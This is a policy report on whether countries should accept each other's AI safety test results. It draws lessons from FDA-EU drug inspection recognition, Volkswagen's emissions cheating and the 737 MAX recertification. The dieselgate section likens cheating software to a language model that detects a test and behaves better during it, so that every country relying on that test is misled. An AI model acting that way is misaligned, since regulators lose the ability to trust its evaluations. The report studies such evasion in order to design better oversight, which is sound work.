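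The new agreement took effect in November 2017 for the first few countries. The FDA recognised the last of the 28 inspectorates for human medicines in July 2019, five years after it began observing audits and 21 years after the original agreement. Veterinary medicines took until 29 May 2026, and in practice the agreement still does not cover human vaccines.

Recognition can be partial. According to FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*, the agency accepts Malta's inspections for human medicines, except sterile products. It accepts Slovakia's inspections only for one narrow class of ingredients, made in factories that produce nothing else.

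The text of the agreement, USTR's *United States – European Union Amended Sectoral Annex*, from the US Trade Representative's office, is undemanding about method. The two systems need not have identical procedures, provided that an inspection gives enough information to show whether a factory met the rules. Accepting a report means relying on "the factual findings in such document". The annex also gives each side several ways to protect itself:

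- It can reject a report that contains material inconsistencies, or when it has evidence of a serious danger to consumers, but it has to give reasons.
- It can request an existing report, which the other authority must send within 30 days, or ask for a new inspection.
- It can inspect a factory itself after giving written notice, though this is meant to be exceptional.
- It can suspend its recognition of an authority, and on safety grounds it can also stop accepting that authority's earlier reports.

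GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) found that European inspection reports replaced about 100 FDA inspections in the 2019 financial year and almost 200 in 2023. The FDA carried out 1,065 drug inspections itself in 2023, so the reports spared it roughly one in six of the inspections it would otherwise have done. In 2019 it cut routine inspections in the EU by a quarter, according to FDA figures quoted in *MRA: 25% less FDA Inspection in the EU*. The agency used European reports partly so that it could concentrate on riskier factories, and more of its inspectors' foreign trips now go to India and China. However, long-distance travel is one of the main reasons its inspectors resign.

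The evidence that medicines stayed as safe is less clear. Abdoo reports that a US National Academies committee looked at recognition agreements around the world and found surprisingly little data on their successes and problems. A count of avoided inspections does not show what the FDA would have found in them.

The FDA can also use reports from regulators it has not recognised, but it has to assess each one separately. GAO mentions one that was three pages long and had too little detail to use. An AI regulator that relies informally on foreign institutes' reports is in much the same position.

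### How approved cars passed the test and failed on the road

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the EU, a national authority has to approve it. Companies called technical services do the testing, sometimes on the carmaker's own premises. One country's approval is valid throughout the EU (European Court of Auditors, *The EU’s response to the “dieselgate” scandal*, 2019).

Diesel cars had to meet a limit on nitrogen oxides, 80 milligrams per kilometre for the newest models, in a fixed laboratory test whose speeds and temperatures every manufacturer knew in advance. Volkswagen installed software that detected the test and turned the emissions controls fully on, then turned them down again on the road.

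American road tests exposed the cheating. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to drive diesel cars with portable measuring equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit on the road and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. Californian and federal regulators investigated, and in September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency formally accused the company, which then admitted that the software was in 11 million cars worldwide.

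European officials had much of the same evidence. The European Parliament's *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017) concluded that the Commission and national authorities had known since at least 2004–2005 that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. Officials generally blamed the outdated test for the gap. EU authorities ran only the standard test when approving a car, and none looked for cheating software before September 2015, although American regulators had caught manufacturers using it in the 1990s.

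The American authorities had also certified the Volkswagens on laboratory results, and the cars had been on sale there for years, so mutual recognition was not the only cause. But the European system made the error harder to correct. According to the inquiry's official summary, the European Parliament's *Inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017), the EU did not oversee the national authorities, whose expertise and budgets varied widely. Carmakers hired the technical services that tested their cars, which created a potential conflict of interest. No country withdrew an approval when the cheating came to light.

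The European Court of Auditors reported in 2019 that no member state had penalised a manufacturer for breaching the approval rules, though several had used consumer or commercial law. In the United States, Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and a $1.45 billion civil penalty.

The EU has since added a road test and compulsory checks on cars already in use. The Commission can now test cars itself, suspend or withdraw approvals and impose fines. For these tests, it cannot hire the technical service that did the original test, according to a summary of the law on Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation. The auditors warned that carmakers could still design for the new test, which leaves out aggressive driving and temperatures below minus 7 °C.

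A language model that detects a test and behaves better in it presents a similar problem, even if nobody designed it to do so. If twenty countries accepted one institute's result, a model that detected only that institute's test could produce a result that misled all of them. An importing country could also use West Virginia's approach, because measuring the product in ordinary use required no access to the software.

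### What aviation regulators changed after the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators rarely examine a foreign aircraft from scratch. The manufacturer's home regulator certifies the design, and regulators elsewhere validate the certificate, concentrating on features that are new or that their own rules treat differently. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017, and foreign authorities relied largely on the FAA's work when they validated it.

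The Boeing 737 MAX had new flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

Two official reviews found that the FAA's understanding of MCAS was incomplete. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel with experts from nine foreign authorities, found that the documents Boeing submitted to the FAA did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function. In 2020 the US Transportation Department's inspector general reported that Boeing had made the software considerably more powerful during development without submitting certification documents that detailed the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers said they did not. Foreign authorities that relied on the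 FAA were unlikely to know more than its engineers.

These authorities had kept the power to ground the aircraft themselves. China did so on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, and the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, followed on 12 March. The FAA waited until 13 March. None of them needed to understand the software first, because two similar crashes of a new aircraft within five months were reason enough.

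EASA then insisted on approving the design changes itself rather than leaving them to the FAA. It also reviewed related systems that Boeing had not proposed to change and sent its own pilots to fly the modified aircraft. The FAA cleared the 737 MAX in November 2020, and EASA followed ten weeks later. Canada also ran its own flight tests and set extra conditions, including a procedure for silencing a false stall warning that could distract pilots. China did not approve the changes until December 2021.

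EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament in January 2021 that the agency would also become more involved in other American projects and review them more independently. EASA has kept its agreement with the United States, under which it still accepts much of the FAA's routine work.

Few countries can afford their own flight tests. But a small aviation authority deciding whether to let the 737 MAX fly again could compare the conclusions of several large ones. A country importing AI could do the same if more than one institute had independent access to the same closed model.

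### How far AI has got

None of the best-known AI schemes certifies that a model is safe.

| Scheme | What it assesses | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A management process | The company has a system for managing the risks of its AI |
| AEF-1 | The conditions in which an outside tester works | The evaluation met minimum terms on independence, access and transparency |
| Crosswalk between AI Verify and the NIST framework | Neither a process, a tester nor a model | Which parts of the two frameworks correspond |
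| Article 39 of the EU AI Act | A tester outside the EU | The tester may assess high-risk AI systems for the EU market, if its country has an agreement with the EU |

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, has the most complete chain of accreditation and certification. Accredited firms audit companies against it, and another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets out what those firms must be able to do. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. The auditors check that a company assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects its mistakes. They do not have to measure how often its model gives dangerous medical advice, so a certified company can still sell a model that is unsafe for a clinic to use.

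AEF-1 is more relevant because it covers outside evaluations of models. It is a voluntary standard written by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organisations. An importing regulator could use it as a checklist, for instance to check whether the developer could veto publication. But an evaluation can meet such conditions and still use a poor test, and no government has to accept the result.

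In October 2023 Singapore and the US standards agency NIST published a crosswalk between AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework, and NIST's framework for managing AI risk. The crosswalk matches steps in one framework to corresponding steps in the other, which saves companies paperwork. AI Verify does not set a pass mark, and neither government promised to accept the other's test results.

Article 39 is the only one of the four with a route to legal recognition, but that route is for bodies that assess high-risk AI systems, such as those used in medical devices or hiring. It does not cover bodies that assess the general-purpose models underneath. Developers may assess many of these high-risk systems themselves, which leaves little work for foreign testers. The EU must also first sign an agreement with the tester's country, and it does not appear to have signed one that covers AI.

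As of late 2026, no binding agreement appears to require one country to accept another's results on the safety of a foundation model.

The lack of a pass mark is partly deliberate. According to the AI Standards Hub, a catalogue of AI standards, an international specification on evaluating the quality of AI systems gives no exact metrics or thresholds because they vary from system to system. NIST has outlined a general standard for AI testing and does not expect to prescribe methods in detail because they are changing too fast. Both reasons are sensible, but a tester could follow either document and still not know whether a model had passed.

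Accreditation of model testers is mostly still a proposal. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that Britain's AI Security Institute help set requirements for firms that test models used in critical infrastructure, and that the UK Accreditation Service certify the firms that meet them. Other governments could then consider accepting the firms' reports. But the requirements would come from Britain, so a country with different languages or hazards would need a say in them.

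The international network of AI institutes provides the nearest thing to peer review. Its joint exercises have shown how differences in method affect results, but comparing methods is not the same as auditing an institute's competence and independence. In guidance issued in July 2026, NAAIMES asks testers to document every change they make to a test and its effect on the results, which could help auditors. The guidance does not settle whether cheaper evaluations that use less computing power count as good practice. A poor country would want that settled before signing any agreement, because a partner could otherwise reject its tests on those grounds.

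### Whether to recognise results now

The main reason to start soon is that few people can test a frontier model well, and most of them work for developers or a handful of institutes. If twenty countries each tested the same twelve models a year, they would need 240 evaluations. They would need only 24 if all twenty accepted the same two independent evaluations of each model, and testers could use some of the time saved to test the models in local languages and products.

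Small markets would gain the most, because a developer may ignore a request from Peru or Kenya alone but answer a joint request from twenty countries, especially if one set of tests satisfies them all. Small countries can join such arrangements. According to RAPS, the EU already had medicines agreements with New Zealand and Israel in 2017, although Israel's had some exclusions.

Opponents of mutual recognition can point out that AI models have no agreed pass mark, but the medicines case only partly supports them. The EU and the United States recognise each other's inspection findings, and each still applies its own rules. AI institutes could likewise accept a finding that a named version of a model gave six dangerous answers in 3,000, and each country could decide whether that was too many. But American and European inspectors already had detailed manufacturing rules to check against, so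 their findings covered similar things. A health ministry cannot use an institute's measurements of a model's hacking ability, even if it accepts them as accurate.

The Volkswagen emissions case shows that a pass mark can also give false confidence. The limit was exact and binding, but the test was a bad guide to emissions in ordinary driving. Countries that agree too early on a pass mark for a weak AI test could repeat this mistake in all their markets.

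A stronger objection is that developers update models so quickly that a test result can soon be out of date. The 737 MAX supports this objection, because one undocumented change to a single function left key certification engineers with a mistaken understanding of the aircraft. Developers change models much more often than Boeing changes aircraft. At the rate DeepSeek replaced the model behind "deepseek-chat", it would release about thirty versions in the five years the FDA spent assessing European inspectorates.

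Recognising a testing institute avoids some of this difficulty, because an institute's competence changes more slowly than a model does. Each test result would still have to lapse when the developer changed the product in a way that could affect the result.

Developers might also look for the most lenient assessor. Suppose five recognised testers each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, and their errors are independent. A developer that could try them in turn and publish only the first pass would get an unsafe model approved 41 per cent of the time. The European car system was open to this, since carmakers dealt with many national authorities of uneven quality and paid the technical services themselves.

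A medicine manufacturer has much less choice of inspector. Under the annex, each side has to accept reports from the authority where the factory is located, so a manufacturer in Ireland cannot choose a more lenient inspector in Malta. A model can be tested anywhere, so an AI agreement would need another way to stop developers from choosing their testers. The participating countries could assign testers by lot and pay them from a common fund. They could also require developers to disclose every evaluation they commission, including those with poor results.

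Together, the three cases favour a narrow agreement over a full one or none. Importing countries could agree to accept factual findings from named institutes about specified versions of a model. They could copy most of the other terms from the medicines annex: full reports within 30 days, prompt alerts about serious faults, a right to repeat any test, and a right to suspend an institute. Without confidentiality terms like those the FDA negotiated, institutes would never share their most useful evidence, such as a working jailbreak. No such agreement could make a developer, or the developer's government, give an institute access to a model.

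Analysts disagree about how countries might get even this far. According to a Chatham House study cited by Schwab and colleagues, meaningful global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis. Hodes, whom they also cite, expects voluntary commitments to gradually develop into shared assessments and standards. Car regulators changed course after a scandal and aviation regulators after two crashes, which fits the first view. The medicines agreement fits the second, because it revived after FDA staff began observing audits that the Europeans were already doing. An importing country could ask now to send one of its testers to observe the next British or Singaporean evaluation.
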